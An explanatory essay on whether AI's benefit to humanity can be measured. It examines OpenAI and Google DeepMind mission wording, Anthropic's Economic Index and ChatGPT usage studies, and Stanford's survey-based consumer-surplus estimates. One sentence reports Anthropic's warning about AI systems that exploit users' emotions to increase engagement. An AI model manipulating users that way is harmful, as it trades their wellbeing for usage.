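# Whether AI's benefit to humanity as a whole can be measured

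## What the claim that AI benefits humanity says

Several of the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) say their purpose is to benefit humanity. OpenAI, the American developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, states its mission on its *About* page as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that governs the company, uses the same sentence. The mission of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Whether such a benefit can be measured depends first on what these statements mean.

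The two missions claim less than they seem to. Neither specifies a quantity that should rise, such as income, years of healthy life or satisfaction with life. Neither gives a date or says whether people should be better off than today or than in a world where nobody had built the systems. The population is also unclear, because "humanity" could mean the total, the average or every single person. Google (2023) writes elsewhere of benefiting "everyone". In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI's wording changed from "humanity" to "all of humanity" in its filing for 2024 and no longer mentioned safety. Gioino (2026) also reported the removal of safety.

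None of this is unusual for a mission statement, and a company can honestly pursue a goal it has not defined. But anyone who wants to know whether the company has reached that goal must supply the missing parts of the definition.

### What "aligned" can mean

Researchers use *alignment* for the work of making an AI system's behaviour match what people want, but "what people want" can mean several things. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes six possible targets: the instructions someone gives, the intentions behind them, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they knew more, their interests or wellbeing, and values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) still describes these targets as often confused in the literature.

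Four levels of alignment are enough for discussing measurement. A system can follow instructions, satisfy its user's preferences, improve its user's life, or benefit humanity. *Humanity-level alignment* is the standard that a system, or AI as a whole, is aligned only if it leaves humanity better off.

Suppose a woman who is looking for work asks a chatbot for a cover letter. If it writes one of the length and tone she asked for, it has followed her instructions. If she likes the letter and gives it a thumbs-up, it has also satisfied her preferences. But it improves her life only if the letter helps her get a job she is glad to have, and the letter may be so bland that the employer rejects it. If she does get the job, she takes a place that another applicant would have filled. Once every applicant has the same tool, employers may be reading longer letters to fill the same number of posts.

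So success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. Gabriel noted that our intentions can be faulty even when we express them clearly, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that preferences can be misinformed, irrational or unethical. Behaviour is also weak evidence of how well someone's life is going. A person may click on a link without benefiting from it, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out. This matters because developers train models partly on what people choose. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper with authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, notes that training on human preference rankings works the same way whatever the preferences contain. The method therefore does not ensure that the resulting model helps people flourish.

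The largest gap is between benefiting one user and benefiting humanity. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* observed that much alignment research has focused on a single human operator. A system that serves its operator perfectly can still help that person harm everyone else. That is why *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* calls for limits on what users can get an assistant to do to people who never chose to use it.

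Humanity-level alignment doesn't require a model to follow every instruction. Humanity is better off when a model refuses to help a user design a pathogen. Humanity-level alignment also differs from Gabriel's last target, values, which concerns the principles that govern a system's conduct rather than the outcomes. A model could follow fair and widely accepted principles in every conversation while automation left most people poorer.

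Safety figures have a similar limit. Laukkonen and colleagues cite a rise in the share of harmful requests that language models reject, from almost zero in the first models to more than 97 per cent. That is a real achievement in avoiding harm, but it does not show whether the answers that models do give improve anyone's life. Laukkonen and colleagues also describe a wide middle region of behaviour that is neither unsafe nor reliably good for people.

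### Benefit as a difference between two worlds

To claim that AI benefits humanity is to compare two worlds:

benefit = W(world with AI) − W(world without AI)

Here W is a number that sums up how people's lives go. If the difference is positive, AI has left humanity better off; if it is negative, worse off. Person by person, with x for how a life goes with AI and y for how a life goes without it, the same formula reads:

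benefit = W(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) − W(y₁, y₂, …, yₘ)

The two lists can differ in length because a technology that saves or takes lives changes who there is to count. Whether or not anyone believes W can be literally calculated, the formula requires something to put in for each x, some way of knowing the y's, a rule for combining them, and a decision about when an estimate of the difference is good enough to accept.

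The x's need an *outcome*, an account of what makes a life go well in a form that someone can observe, such as years of healthy life. OpenAI's writing offers several. In *Our principles* (2026), Sam Altman, its chief executive, wants people to be "happier and more fulfilled", to have more agency and to live more meaningful lives. A later OpenAI statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, gives "human empowerment" as the thing to maximize. These outcomes can conflict. Altman imagines periods in which OpenAI would have to trade some empowerment for more resilience, and a measure of benefit would have to specify how much resilience makes up for a given loss of empowerment. Research on flourishing covers health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships, according to Laukkonen and colleagues, who add that the ingredients of a good life may vary with culture.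 In practice people settle for a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the benefit they care about. Life expectancy is a proxy for health, and the job-seeker's thumbs-up is a poor proxy for benefit.

The y's are harder because nobody can observe the *counterfactual*, the world as it would have been without AI or with less of it. For the job-seeker, it is the letter she would have written herself. Comparing today with the past is no substitute, as OpenAI's favourite analogy shows. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) liken AI to the arrival of electricity. They write that by the end of the twentieth century the average lifespan had grown by about 23 years and average income, after inflation, by about half. They attribute a good part of these gains to advances that electrification enabled or sped up.

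But the 23 years are the whole change in lifespan between two dates, and electricity may have caused only part of it. Electrification accounts for 8 of those years if lifespans would have grown by 15 without widespread electric power, but for only 1 if they would have grown by 22. Altman and Pachocki don't estimate what that growth would have been. Few people doubt that electricity helped, and the essay explains well how it did, through pumps, refrigerators and lights at night. A plausible mechanism like that supports the claim that electricity lengthened lives, but doesn't show by how much. Working out how much of an observed change a technology caused is called *attribution*.

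W also needs a rule for turning many people's gains and losses into one ranking of outcomes, which economists call a *social welfare function*. Suppose three people's lives rate 5, 5 and 5 without AI and 10, 6 and 2 with it. The total rises from 15 to 18 and two of the three are better off, but the change is a loss, from 5 to 2, under a rule based only on the worst-off person. In an essay covered by SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025), Altman reads history as showing that technological progress improves most of the metrics people care about "on average and over the long-term", while greater equality does not follow from the technology. Judging by the average and the long term already assumes a particular W, and someone who cares about the worst-off, or about the next ten years, would choose a different one.

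*Broad benefit* is a gain in how people's lives go that reaches most of the population, well beyond the users, the owners or any one country. A cheap vaccine that nearly every country gives its children is an example. Broad benefit is a stricter standard than a positive total, because a large enough boom in the shares of AI companies could make the total positive without improving most people's lives.

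Last, someone has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Any estimate will have a margin of error, so there must be a rule for how large and how certain a gain must be, and the company making the claim can't be the only one to apply it. To *certify* broad benefit is to declare, under a stated standard and with independent checking, that the evidence has shown it, much as a drug regulator declares a medicine effective after trials. OpenAI already reasons this way about danger. In *People must remain in control of the future*, it proposes a series of capability thresholds that developers could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. For these thresholds it would use perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) together with other evaluations. The statement has no matching threshold for benefit. A public benefit corporation such as OpenAI's must issue an annual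 benefit report, but its own board decides how to weigh the interests in it, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*.

Some further terms describe the tools for this work and the ways in which they can fail.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Any index, survey, statistic or study that someone offers as a measure of AI's effect on people | A yearly survey of life satisfaction among users and non-users |
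| Consumer surplus | The value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it | Someone who would pay $30 a month for a $20 chatbot gains $10 |
| Willingness to accept (WTA) | The smallest payment for which a person would give up something they already have | A user would go without her chatbot for a month for $40, but not for $39 |
| Spillover | An effect of one person's AI use on people who did not choose it | An applicant loses a job to a rival whose chatbot wrote the better letter |
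| Missing intercept | The part of an effect that reaches everyone alike and therefore vanishes when researchers compare groups with each other | AI makes food cheaper in two towns equally, and a comparison of the towns shows no effect |
| Unfalsifiable in practice | Testable in logic, but with no test available that the claim's defenders would have to accept as decisive | "AI will prove good for us in the long run", with no date for the long run |

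### One model, one company's products, or AI as a whole

Describing "the world without AI" also requires deciding whether to remove a single model, everything one company sells, or all AI. For a single model, the natural comparison is with the model it replaced or with a rival's, and the difference may be slight even when AI as a whole has had a large effect.

OpenAI's mission covers AGI built by anyone. The company will consider the mission fulfilled if its work "aids others" in bringing about AGI that benefits humanity, so ChatGPT's success or failure in a given year would neither confirm nor refute the claim that AI benefits humanity. The benefits may also come from systems other than chatbots. Google DeepMind lists among its achievements AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and programs that forecast the weather. A patient who takes a drug that began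 with a predicted protein structure may never have used an AI product, and so would not appear in any company's customer records.

Adding up the measured benefit of each AI product doesn't give the benefit of AI as a whole. For example, two chatbots might be so alike that their users would hardly notice a switch. Having both might be worth 10 to the world, having either one alone 9, and having neither 0. Removing just one chatbot would then reduce the benefit by 1, but removing both would reduce it by 10. Careful studies of the two companies would each find a benefit of 1, for a total of 2 instead of 10.

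Assessing products one at a time can also overstate AI's benefit. If one laboratory's launch pushes its rivals to hurry, an assessment of any single product will leave out the added risk. OpenAI describes this kind of pressure when it writes of making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards.

### Forecast, record and promise

A *forecast* of benefit is about what will happen, such as Altman's belief that AI "will be hugely beneficial on the whole". A *promise* is about what the speaker will do, as when Google DeepMind writes that it is "working to ensure AI benefits everyone", or when Altman promises to resist the concentration of power in a few hands. A *record* is about what has already happened, such as how many patients recovered who would not have recovered without AI. Only a record can supply a present value for the formula,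 though people often offer forecasts or promises instead.

Each of the three can also fail without the others. A company can keep all its promises and humanity can still end up worse off, because the result depends on governments, rivals and luck. Altman concedes this: "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone." His concession is hard to reconcile with a mission whose main verb is "ensure", and it makes the mission easiest to read as a promise of effort. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page also includes a condition, that AI could do harm unless people develop and deploy it responsibly. A bad outcome would not disprove a forecast with that condition, since its author could always blame the deployment.

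Some promises are easier to check. One of the three goals that Altman and Pachocki set for OpenAI is to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". If people agreed on a definition of AGI, someone could count how many people have one. That would measure access, but the benefit would still depend on what people did with their AGI and what others did to them.

The companies' statements contain fewer records. OpenAI writes that AI is speeding up scientific discovery, making new businesses possible and helping to find treatments for diseases, but gives no figures. When it does describe a population, it describes its users. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) reports as many women as men among its users, and more users who earn under $100,000 than over it, and describes this as mirroring the global workforce. Most of the world's workers earn far less than $100,000, so almost any popular free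 product would have more users below that income than above it. Even if OpenAI's users matched the world's population exactly, we would still have to find out what the product did for them.

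## Records of how AI is used

Every conversation with a chatbot passes through the computers of the company that runs it, so the company can see what people use AI for and how often. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American company that develops the chatbot Claude, both publish analyses of these records and draw conclusions from them about AI's value to the economy. The records capture real behaviour on a very large scale, but counting conversations doesn't measure how much better people's lives are because of AI.

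### How the Anthropic Economic Index works

Anthropic publishes its analysis as a series of reports and datasets called the Anthropic Economic Index. The January 2026 edition, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), uses a random sample from one week in November 2025. The sample contains a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website, and a million records from its API, the interface through which businesses build Claude into their own software. Because Anthropic samples conversations rather than people, frequent users are more likely to appear than occasional ones. Each API record is a single request with its response, and may be part of a longer task.

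Anthropic analyzes sampled conversations with a tool called Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), which it describes in *Enabling independent research*. Claude reads the anonymized transcripts and answers a fixed set of questions about each one. No employee reads the conversations. To protect privacy, Anthropic also discards results for very small groups, such as a task within a country that doesn't meet the minimum of 15 conversations and five accounts.

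Claude then matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks each occupation involves. The most common match, at 6 per cent of Claude.ai conversations, was modifying software to correct errors. The match depends on the kind of work, not who does it, so a teenager fixing a computer game can count towards the same task as a professional programmer.

To compare countries, Anthropic uses a measure that Anthropic (2025) introduced in an earlier edition:

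usage index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of working-age population

On Anthropic's index of Claude use, a value of 1 means that a country's share of use equals its share of the working-age population. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, Australia led with 6.40, while Uruguay had 1.89 and Haiti 0.14, according to El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude*. Per person of working age, Australians therefore used Claude about 46 times as much as Haitians. Because the index is a ratio of shares, it measures how use is distributed across countries but not total use. If use doubled in every country, every value would stay the same.

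The January edition added five "economic primitives", Anthropic's name for simple measures of how people use Claude.

| Primitive | What Claude estimates from the transcript | Claude.ai average, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | How long the task would take a person alone and with AI, and whether the conversation covers several tasks | 3.1 hours alone, 15 minutes with AI |
| Human and AI skills | The schooling needed to understand the prompt and the response, and whether the user could have done the task alone | 12.2 years of schooling for prompts |
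| Use case | Whether the conversation is for work, coursework or personal purposes | 46% work, 19% coursework, 35% personal |
| AI autonomy | How far the user leaves decisions to Claude, from 1 to 5 | About 3.5 |
| Task success | Whether Claude completed the task | 67% |

Claude therefore judges its own success, and a success rate of 67 per cent means that Claude rated two thirds of the conversations as successful. Its ratings are not always favourable, since the rate for API records was only 49 per cent. Anthropic compared its classifiers with a human researcher's ratings on a small set of conversations about which users had sent feedback, and it calls the measures "directionally accurate" rather than exact. The more serious limitation is that a transcript ends before most of the consequences begin. The job-seeker's cover letter can count as a success whether or not it gets her an interview.

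### What the 2026 editions found

Between November 2025 and February 2026, Claude.ai attracted more casual users. Anthropic (2026) reported in the March edition, *Learning curves*, that the ten most common tasks fell from 24 to 19 per cent of conversations, and personal use rose from 35 to 42 per cent. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. People asked more about sports results, the weather and home maintenance. Anthropic values each task at the average hourly wage of the American workers who perform it, and by that measure the average value of a task on Claude.ai fell from $49.30 to $47.90. But this fall is weak evidence about benefit, because someone who learns from a chatbot how to stop a leak may gain more than an office worker who gets a slightly better memo.

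Where AI is used matters more for broad benefit. In the January edition, a country with 1 per cent higher GDP per person had about 0.7 per cent more Claude use per person. By February, the twenty countries with the heaviest use accounted for 48 per cent of all use after adjusting for population, up from 45 per cent. Within the United States, the gaps between states were narrowing, but with one more quarter of data Anthropic raised its estimate of how long they would take to close from 2–5 years in January to 5–9 years in March.

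For the June edition, Anthropic replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling and began to classify what conversations produced. About 93 per cent produced some output, most often an explanation (17 per cent), a document or report (15 per cent) or guidance (11 per cent). Personal use rose from around 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends.

Anthropic also conceded that "usage data only carries so much information", and in April 2026 it launched a survey of users. It linked the answers of about 9,700 people to records of their use. Of these people, 86 per cent said they worked faster, 82 per cent said they could do a wider range of work, and 69 per cent said they produced better work. Fifty-seven per cent said that AI had made their skills more valuable. But one in ten thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, and more than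 a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60 per cent.

The respondents were already regular users of Claude, because Anthropic dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period it studied. Only 12 per cent were women. About 30 per cent worked in computing and mathematical occupations, which employ 4 per cent of American workers. The 86 per cent figure is good evidence that regular users feel faster, but not that people in general would.

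In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard for the index still listed 26 June as the date of its last update. The company's later studies, on scientists, businesses and wellbeing, are separate from the index.

### From time saved to national productivity

Anthropic also uses its records to estimate how much AI could add to American productivity. Claude estimates how long each task takes with and without AI. If an hour's work takes ten minutes with AI, the speedup is sixfold. Anthropic then applies a rule called Hulten's theorem, weighting the logarithm of each speedup by the task's share of wages and adding up the results. It assumes that the gain arrives over ten years, together with additional investment. The estimate in the January edition was an extra 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year.

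That figure is based on every attempt succeeding. To correct it, Anthropic multiplied each task's saving by the task's success rate. In the example, the logarithm of 6 is about 1.8, and multiplying it by a success rate of 67 per cent gives 1.2, which corresponds to a speedup of 3.3 instead of 6. The correction lowered the estimate for the economy from 1.8 points to 1.2 with Claude.ai data and to 1.0 with API data.

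Even after the correction, the estimate is too high if failed attempts take time. Suppose a worker spends ten minutes on every attempt with AI, and one attempt in three fails, leaving her with the full hour's work to do by hand. Her average time is then 30 minutes, so AI makes her only twice as fast. Anthropic's correction fits a different case, in which workers know beforehand which parts of a job AI can handle and use it only for those.

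Anthropic also corrects for bottlenecks. For example, a teacher who plans lessons faster still spends the same number of hours in the classroom. The correction uses an *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily workers can replace one task with another. If it is below 1, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up hold back the whole job, while a value above 1 means workers can shift towards the tasks where AI helps most.

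| Assumptions | Extra productivity growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Every attempt succeeds (elasticity 1) | 1.8 |
| Savings scaled by success rate | 1.2 (Claude.ai), 1.0 (API) |
| Bottlenecks within jobs (elasticity 0.5) | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Bottlenecks, with savings scaled by success rate | 0.8 (Claude.ai), 0.6 (API) |
| Easy shifting between tasks (elasticity 1.5) | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Every attempt succeeds, and very rare tasks also count | About 5 |

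The last row comes from a footnote. Anthropic normally counts only tasks that appear at least 200 times in the million conversations. When it included tasks that appeared as few as 15 times, the estimate rose to about 5 points. Anthropic says it chose 200 because this reproduced the 1.8 points it had found earlier with a sample of 100,000 conversations. One defence of the choice is that the new cut-off is close, as a proportion of the sample, to the privacy minimum that applied to the old one. But the agreement between the two estimates can't count as independent confirmation. Depending on the assumptions, the estimate from the same million Claude.ai conversations ranges from 0.8 to about 5 points.

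All of these estimates also depend on what users would have done without AI. The 3.1 hours that an average task would take without AI count as saved only if the user would otherwise have spent them. Someone who would never have spent an afternoon planning a holiday gains a plan but saves no time. Although the inputs are records, the result is a forecast of what would happen over ten years if AI use became widespread.

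### ChatGPT and counts of users

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is a similar analysis of OpenAI's chatbot. Most of the team had ties to OpenAI, and the economist David Deming joined from Harvard. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the study drew on 1.5 million conversations. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of them. The study concludes that ChatGPT "provides economic value through decision support", meaning that it helps people decide what to do.

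Counting the topics of people's messages isn't enough to show that AI benefits them. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) includes the instructions for its classifiers. One classifier labels a message 1 if it seems related to someone's job and 0 if it doesn't, with "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of a 0. Another separates requests for information or advice from requests to perform a task. These labels describe what the user wanted. Advice creates value only if it is also sound and the user either acts on it or is at least better off for having considered it.

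The two companies' records also differ on how much people use AI for work. Work accounted for 46 per cent of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025, but Chatterji and colleagues put ChatGPT's global work share at only 27 per cent. A later study with the same title as theirs, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), cites that figure and found a work share of 18.5 per cent in India. In all four countries it covers (India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan), personal use made up more than half of conversations, and health and wellness was a leading personal topic. Someone who had only Claude's records would think people use AI mainly for work.

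Claude use was becoming slightly more concentrated in the heaviest-using countries, while Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT was growing faster in lower-income countries than in richer ones. They estimate that around 10 per cent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, and OpenAI reported 700 million weekly users when it announced the study. Early users were disproportionately male, but that gap had narrowed dramatically. Adults under 26 sent nearly half of the messages, according to Fuqua School of Business' *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*.

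A count of weekly users treats a person who asks one question a week the same as a person who works with the chatbot all day. Counts of firms have a similar weakness, and they also depend on how the survey question is worded. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. Until November 2025 it asked about AI in producing goods or services, and since then it has asked about AI in any business function. A bakery whose bookkeeper used a chatbot could truthfully answer no in October and yes in December. A rise in reported use across that date therefore mixes new adoption with a broader definition. Neither version of the question measures whether the business or its workers are better off.

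### From use to benefit

People who infer benefit from use have a reasonable case. People can usually stop using a chatbot, and using one takes time and sometimes money. If hundreds of millions of them keep coming back, they are probably getting something they value more than the time and any money they spend. Economists call this reasoning *revealed preference*, and we rely on it all the time, as when we conclude that people like bread because they keep buying it.

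People return to AI out of habit, out of compulsion or because an employer tells them to, as well as because it helps them. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* reports that in Anthropic's 2026 wellbeing survey of Claude users, 86 per cent called their AI use a deliberate choice, although 38 per cent said they sometimes opened it from habit. In its research on emotional uses of Claude, Anthropic warns of AI systems that exploit users' emotions to increase engagement or revenue. Usage records may show the same number of conversations for a lonely person who can't stop talking to a chatbot as for someone it helps every day.

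Employees may not get to choose whether they use AI at work. Anthropic interviewed 58 of its business customers for a report in November 2026, and five said they had dismissed employees who refused to adopt AI, according to Head Topics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*. AI may well make those firms more productive, but their employees' use of it shows the managers' preferences rather than the employees' own.

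Use can also rise because life has become harder. In the June edition of the index, requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Most of these users had a form to send in, so the increase doesn't show that they gained eight times as much from Claude. Requests for sleep advice peaked at around 5 a.m. If they doubled next year, the cause might be that Claude was helping more people with their sleep or that more people were sleeping badly.

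The amount of use is also a poor guide to its importance. Anthropic found that conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations generally use more computing, but there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks involve about a twentieth as much text. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis accounts for 33.7 per cent of researchers' Claude sessions, but the scientists surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data higher among the activities important to their results.

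Anthropic's wellbeing survey is a more direct check because it linked people's answers to their usage records. The company questioned 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026) reports that people's wellbeing had almost no relationship with how much time they spent with Claude, how many conversations they had or how long they had been users. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) reports that wellbeing was more closely linked to how people approached AI. HuffPost Greece adds that even the heaviest 1 per cent of users showed no sign of lower wellbeing, which counts against the fear that heavy use is generally a symptom of distress.

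Claude could still benefit people despite this result. If unhappy people turn to Claude more often and it cheers them up, heavy users could look average even though each of them has gained. Anthropic stresses that it found only correlations. But the result makes it hard to assume that twice as many hours of use means twice the benefit.

The people missing from the records are a larger problem. Some of them tried the product and left. Anthropic found that people who had joined Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users, and 3 points more likely when it compared them on the same tasks. They may have learned to use Claude better, or less successful users may have left. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't observe people who signed up and then gave up. Suppose 60 of 100 new users succeed in 80 per cent of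 their conversations and the other 40 succeed in 40 per cent. The average success rate is 64 per cent. If those 40 leave, it rises to 80 per cent without anyone having learned anything. Follow-up surveys can lose the same people. In the wellbeing study, those who had cut back on Claude dropped out more often, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic*.

Claude also affects people who don't use it. Records of Claude conversations miss these effects, such as when an applicant loses a job to someone who used Claude. Collecting more conversations wouldn't help, because they all come from users. A survey of the general public can reach non-users. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, of whom 64 per cent said they feared that AI would cause job losses and 48 per cent placed curing diseases among their top three hopes for it. These answers, like the conversation records, don't measure AI's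 actual effects.

Usage records provide early evidence, in more detail than surveys can. People forget what they did last month, and they may not admit to a researcher that they asked a chatbot about an embarrassing illness. National statistics show a change only once it is large. Anthropic points out that research on smartphones and social media often came long after both had become part of everyday life, whereas its own records now track AI use hour by hour. Outside economists have already used Anthropic's distinction between automating a task and assisting with it to study changes in employment. Data like these are a good starting point for deciding where to look for AI's effects on people, although outsiders depend on the companies for access.

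Usage records can also count against a claim of broad benefit, because a product can directly help only the people who use it. If people in Haiti hardly use Claude, it can't be directly benefiting most of them, even if it helps many Australians. They may still benefit from AI by using a rival chatbot, or indirectly from a medicine that AI helped to discover. The number of people who use a product is therefore an upper limit on how many it helps directly, but not a lower limit, since some users may not benefit.

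## What people would accept to give up AI

Economists value what users get from AI by estimating their willingness to accept (WTA), the smallest payment for which they would go without it for a while. These amounts are in dollars, so researchers can add them up. A group centred on Stanford University has done this for the United States using answers to one survey question, and estimates that consumers gain $183 billion a year as of July 2026.

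### GDP-B

The surveys are part of a project called GDP-B. Gross domestic product (GDP) values what a country produces in a year at its price, so a free chatbot adds very little to GDP, however useful it is. If a family cancels a $10 translation app because a free chatbot translates just as well, GDP can fall even though the family is better off. The B stands for "benefits", according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, and GDP-B counts what people gain from goods and services instead of what they spend on them.

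Slides on GDP-B from ESCoE (2025), a British research centre for economic statistics, define the gain from free goods as

WTA = c(u, p, 0) − c(u, p, z)

Here c is the least a person must spend to reach wellbeing u at prices p. She has no free goods in the first term and the amount z of them in the second. Suppose a student with a free chatbot needs $2,000 a month to live as well as she does now, and would need $2,030 without it. Her WTA is then $30 a month.

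The formula also works for people who pay for AI. A subscriber who gives up her chatbot also stops paying for it, and she takes that saving into account when deciding what payment to accept. Her WTA therefore equals her consumer surplus.

Researchers could instead ask what people would pay to get AI, but most users already have it. The two questions can also have very different answers. Someone with $15 to spare can pay at most $15 for a month of access, but she could demand $500 to give it up.

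### One offer to each person

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American users of generative AI in July 2025 and March 2026. Both surveys recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity, and excluded anyone who had never used the tools. The March survey produced 1,908 usable responses.

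The researchers offered each person one amount, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, to give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for a month from the next morning. Because the offer covers all the tools at once, it avoids the problem of valuing similar chatbots one at a time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in valuation between users of different chatbots, which suggests that many people would switch if they lost only one.

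A yes or no is easier to give than a price, but it reveals little about any one person. Someone who refuses $20 might hold out for $25 or for $2,500. The researchers therefore combine everyone's answers in a *logit model*, a standard formula for how the chance of a "yes" changes with the size of the offer:

probability of accepting $p = Λ(α + β ln p)

The function Λ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers choose α and β to fit the answers, and β determines how quickly acceptance rises as the offer grows. The median WTA, m, is the offer that half of users would accept. With a little algebra, the share who would refuse an offer of $p becomes

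share refusing = 1 ÷ (1 + (p/m)^β)

The mean WTA is the area under this curve. If the offer rises one dollar at a time and we count the people who still refuse at each step, someone who would hold out for $40 is counted at each of the first forty steps. The counts therefore add up to the total of everyone's valuations, and dividing that total by the number of people gives the mean. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stop the calculation at their highest offer, $500.

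For March 2026 they get a mean of $124.50 a month. They take the number of users from a separate study of adoption, which found that 56 per cent of American adults used generative AI, and apply that rate to the population aged 18 to 64. The annual total is then

$124.50 × 115.33 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
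| Median WTA per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.78 million | 115.33 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The total rose by $56 billion. Higher valuations alone would have added $31 billion, and more users alone would have added $19 billion. The other $5 billion or so comes from the combination, because the new users are also counted at the higher valuation.

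By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that individual valuations had fallen slightly since March. For the total to rise anyway, the number of users must have grown by more than 6 per cent, to over 122 million. These new users may have lowered the average even if nobody had come to value AI less, because people who adopt a product late are often less keen on it.

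The same researchers' earlier figure was $97 billion for 2024. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an article in which Collis and Brynjolfsson compare it with roughly $7 billion of American revenue from the generative AI products of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their newer estimate with $14.2 billion, an estimate of worldwide consumer revenue in 2025, and conclude that users get most of the gains. That is plausible for a product that three quarters of the respondents don't pay for. But a full account would also include the companies' profits or losses. If investors are covering the cost of free chatbots, their losses offset part of the users' gain.

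### The typical user and the average user

In March 2026, the mean amount users would accept to give up AI for a month was $124.50, but half would have done it for about $11. The mean was higher because a minority of users wanted far more than the rest. If nine people would each accept $10 and a tenth person wants $1,160, the mean is $125 and the median is $10.

The published mean and median are enough to calculate β, which is about 0.41, and the rest of the curve. About 27 per cent of users would give up AI for a month for $1, while about 29 per cent would refuse $100. More than two thirds of the $124.50 mean comes from the part of the curve above $100, even though most users would accept $100 or less.

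The mean is the right figure for a total, because multiplying it by the number of users gives the sum of their valuations. Multiplying the median by the number of users would give only about $16 billion a year, which isn't an estimate of the total gain. But the median is more informative about whether most people benefit. It was 52 cents in a smaller survey of 502 people in December 2024 and has since risen to $11 a month, which is still modest for a technology whose developers expect it to transform everyone's life.

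Some groups value AI much more than others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the median valuation is about $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones, after taking other characteristics into account. It is also about $9 higher for men than for women, and about $9 higher for people who use AI for work than for those who don't. Higher income is only weakly associated with valuation, and the researchers detected no association with having a college degree. Even so, $100 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so adding up dollar valuations doesn't necessarily measure total wellbeing.

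### Why the total depends on the cap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their $500 limit conservative because they count anyone who would demand more as demanding exactly $500. That is correct, but the limit also largely determines their result.

If β were 1, the area under the curve up to $500 would be

m × ln(1 + 500/m) = 11.48 × ln(44.6) ≈ $44

The published mean is nearly three times as large, so the fitted curve must fall more slowly than that, and β must be below 1. When β is 1 or less, the area under the curve has no limit, so without a cap the average user's valuation would be infinite. With a β of exactly 1, each doubling of the cap eventually adds about the same amount to the mean, and with a β below 1, each doubling adds more than the one before.

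Nobody thinks that it is. The fitted formula simply can't give a mean without a cap, and the choice of cap makes a large difference. These are the results for the March 2026 survey with a β of 0.41 and four different caps:

| Highest valuation counted | Mean WTA per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | about $65 | about $90 billion |
| $500 | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | about $200 | about $280 billion |
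| $5,000 | about $590 | about $810 billion |

The caps above $500 require guesses about offers that nobody received. The $500 cap stays within the range of offers made, but the evidence there is also thin. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 12 per cent of respondents rejected the $500 offer. If the random draw spread the seven offers evenly, about 270 people received that offer and about 33 rejected it. The fitted curve gives a refusal rate of about 17 per cent at $500, so it may overstate the number of highly attached users.

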